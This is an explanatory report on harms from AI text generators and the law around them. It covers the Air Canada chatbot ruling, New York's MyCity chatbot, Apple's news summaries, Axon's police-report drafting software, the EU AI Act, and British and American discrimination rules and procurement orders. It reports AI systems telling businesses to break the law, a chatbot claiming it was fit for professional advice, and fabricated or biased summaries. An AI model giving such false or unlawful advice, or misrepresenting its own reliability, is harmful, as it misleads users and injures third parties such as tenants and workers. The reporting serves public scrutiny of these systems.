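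Drafts written by people also need checking. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. By his own method, the damages should have been C$670.88, because two sums in the ruling are each wrong by C$10.

Business Law Today points out that the decision did not come from a court. The decision also leaves open whether a clear disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, which relied on its contract terms but never produced them. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot may not have used a language model, but Rivers's reasoning would apply either way.

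### New York's MyCity chatbot

At a panel in March 2024, a New York official alluded to the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." Later that month, The Markup and THE CITY reported that MyCity's chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. According to its answers, employers could take a cut of workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. A landlord who followed the voucher advice could deny a home to someone who had never used the chatbot.

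Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a notice telling users not to treat the chatbot's answers as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the answer was yes.

The comptroller's auditors were still getting different answers to identical questions in 2025. The chatbot failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed answer when they changed the end to "5 year old kid". They suggest this may disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language. That is a serious possibility, but one pair of questions can't establish it, since the chatbot might have answered the original wording on a second try.

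The technology office claimed that more than 95% of answers were accurate. When the auditors counted all the questions asked in August 2025, they got between 84.8% and 92.7%. The city's release rules required managers to approve test results, but the standards the audit describes mainly concerned speed and stability. On accuracy, the office produced a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible budget cuts. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first reports. Neither The Markup nor the auditors counted the businesses that followed the bad advice.

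A law the city council passed in 2025 requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of the city's software and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign of it in July, although the budget included $1.4 million for six staff.

### Apple's news summaries

In December 2024, Apple's software sent some iPhone users a false alert that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing an insurance executive, had shot himself. The software had generated the alert as a summary of BBC news and displayed it next to the BBC's logo. The BBC complained that month, and in January Apple promised a clearer label. After further criticism, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports.

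Apple brought back notification summaries for news in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), the new summaries were labeled and in italics, and users could report mistakes. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes a warning in the settings that a summary may change a headline's meaning, followed by the instruction "Verify information." Few people are likely to do this, because they use summaries to avoid reading the originals.

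There is little evidence on whether Apple's notification summaries became more accurate. In *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, a 9to5Mac writer who used to notice about one error a week could recall none since the feature returned. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries and found them broadly accurate, but they came from Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet, not from Apple. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* shows that iOS 27 still offers notification summaries.

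Apple's summaries had a problem with bias as well as accuracy. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026) reported an audit of the model that writes them. Summaries of 200 generated news stories mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity 53% of the time when the protagonist was White, 64% when the protagonist was Black, and more than 80% when the protagonist was Hispanic or Asian. A reader of many such summaries would learn to assume that people are White unless told otherwise.

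The auditors also wrote about 70,000 workplace scenarios in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. The model chose one of them in 77% of its summaries, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, which is about half of all the summaries. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* stresses that the researchers used developer tools and made the text ambiguous on purpose, so this isn't the rate on people's phones. It does show how the model tends to handle ambiguous text. In another set of ambiguous scenarios, Apple's model invented an association 15% of the time, compared with 6% for a Google model a third of its size, so errors on this scale are avoidable.

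One result from real news is weaker evidence. The summaries of 200 BBC headlines kept 80% of women's first names and 69% of men's, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. If half the headlines were about women, chance would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. Another possible explanation is that the men were better known by their surnames.

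### Police reports

Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, drafts police reports from the audio of officers' cameras. Prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges may all rely on the final version. Axon claims that the software halves the time it takes to write a report, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). But police in Anchorage, Alaska, didn't keep it after a three-month trial, because it saved no time, according to the headline of Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes small but growing use in Michigan, where a county prosecutor has urged caution.

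Techdirt's *draft one* describes a police report from Utah in which the software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Nobody would believe that in court, but a draft saying a suspect "pulled away" when he had only flinched is much more dangerous, because the officer may accept it and later remember the event that way.

The main dispute is over what police must disclose and keep. Two states have passed laws, California with *Penal Code section 13663* and Utah with *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

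| Requirement | California, from January 2026 | Utah, from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI in the report | Yes, and name each program | Yes |
| Officer vouches for the report | Signs that the facts are true and correct | Certifies having reviewed it for accuracy |
| Keep the first draft | As long as the final report | No |
| Record who used AI, and on which footage | Yes | No |

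The digital-rights group EFF supported California's law because a saved draft shows which words came from the software and which from the officer. EFF says Draft One is designed not to keep this record, so departments would need a modified product or would have to save their own copies. Supporters of the software emphasise the time it saves, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025), but every extra record reduces that saving.

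Keeping the AI draft of a police report seems worth the trouble. Without it, a defence lawyer can learn that an officer used AI but not whether a disputed sentence was the officer's own. California also protects officers by providing that a draft isn't their statement, so the software's mistakes aren't treated as their testimony. A saved draft doesn't always show whether the officer checked it, though. If the final report is identical, the draft may have been perfect or the officer may not have read it.

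Utah considered going further in 2026, when the state senate voted 28–0 for the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill to make police agencies publish their AI policies. According to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the House then returned the bill to the senate, which filed it in March. It apparently did not become law.

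### European and British rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, sets the main transparency duties for text generators. Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Generated text must carry a mark that software can detect, unless the tool only helps with standard editing. Under a political agreement reached in May 2026, generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the mark. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

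None of these duties requires the text to be fair or true. The Act's stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as software that filters job applications, include risk management and human oversight. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery, *The National Law Review* reported that month.

Discrimination law already applies even when an LLM wrote the text. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer can't give Amina a worse reference because of her sex or race. The Act also covers practices that treat everyone alike but put a protected group at a disadvantage without good justification. A council chatbot that fails many disabled users could fall under this rule. Dialect isn't a protected characteristic, so people disadvantaged by how they speak or write would have to show a connection with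 one that is, such as race. The main difficulty is proof, since Amina would need to see Daniel's letter.

In Britain, the NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026) calls for racial equity to be built into AI and for developers to involve patients from diverse communities early. The report followed a national meeting in July 2026. *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026) describes the central demand as compulsory anti-racism requirements. The Observatory is an independent adviser and can't impose them. An enforceable requirement would have to name a test, such as comparing summaries of the same record with the patient described as Black and then as White, and a result that would stop the purchase.

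### American rules on discrimination and "woke" AI

In the United States, the Fair Housing Act bans any notice, statement or advertisement about a home for sale or rent that indicates a preference based on race, religion, sex or certain other characteristics. A generated listing that calls a flat "ideal for a Christian couple" could therefore break the law even if the landlord turned nobody away.

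American law on unintended discrimination is less settled. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on a policy's unequal effects. The order didn't repeal the statutes, so people can still bring their own claims under laws such as the one against employment discrimination.

A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), covers the LLMs that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and "ideologically neutral", and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that should not shape their answers. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as model cards and for a way to report bad output.

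Supporters argue that the government shouldn't pay for software that distorts facts to serve a political cause. They cite Google's image generator, which changed the race of historical figures. They also point out that the order governs federal purchases and that private customers can still buy what they like. They get some support from the finding that instructions to avoid bias can stop a model from recognising real differences between groups.

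Critics reply that the government is imposing its own viewpoint while calling it neutral. Vendors may change the model they sell to everyone, because a separate federal version is expensive, and may drop fairness testing in case an official considers it ideological. This worry is reasonable, because the order uses one side's ideology as its example and no style of writing is neutral to every reader.

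An agency can avoid part of the argument by specifying the task. If it buys a tool to summarise benefit claims, it can require the summary of a case to include the same facts whether the claimant is called Emily or Lakisha. That requirement is compatible with the order and is also an ordinary fairness test.
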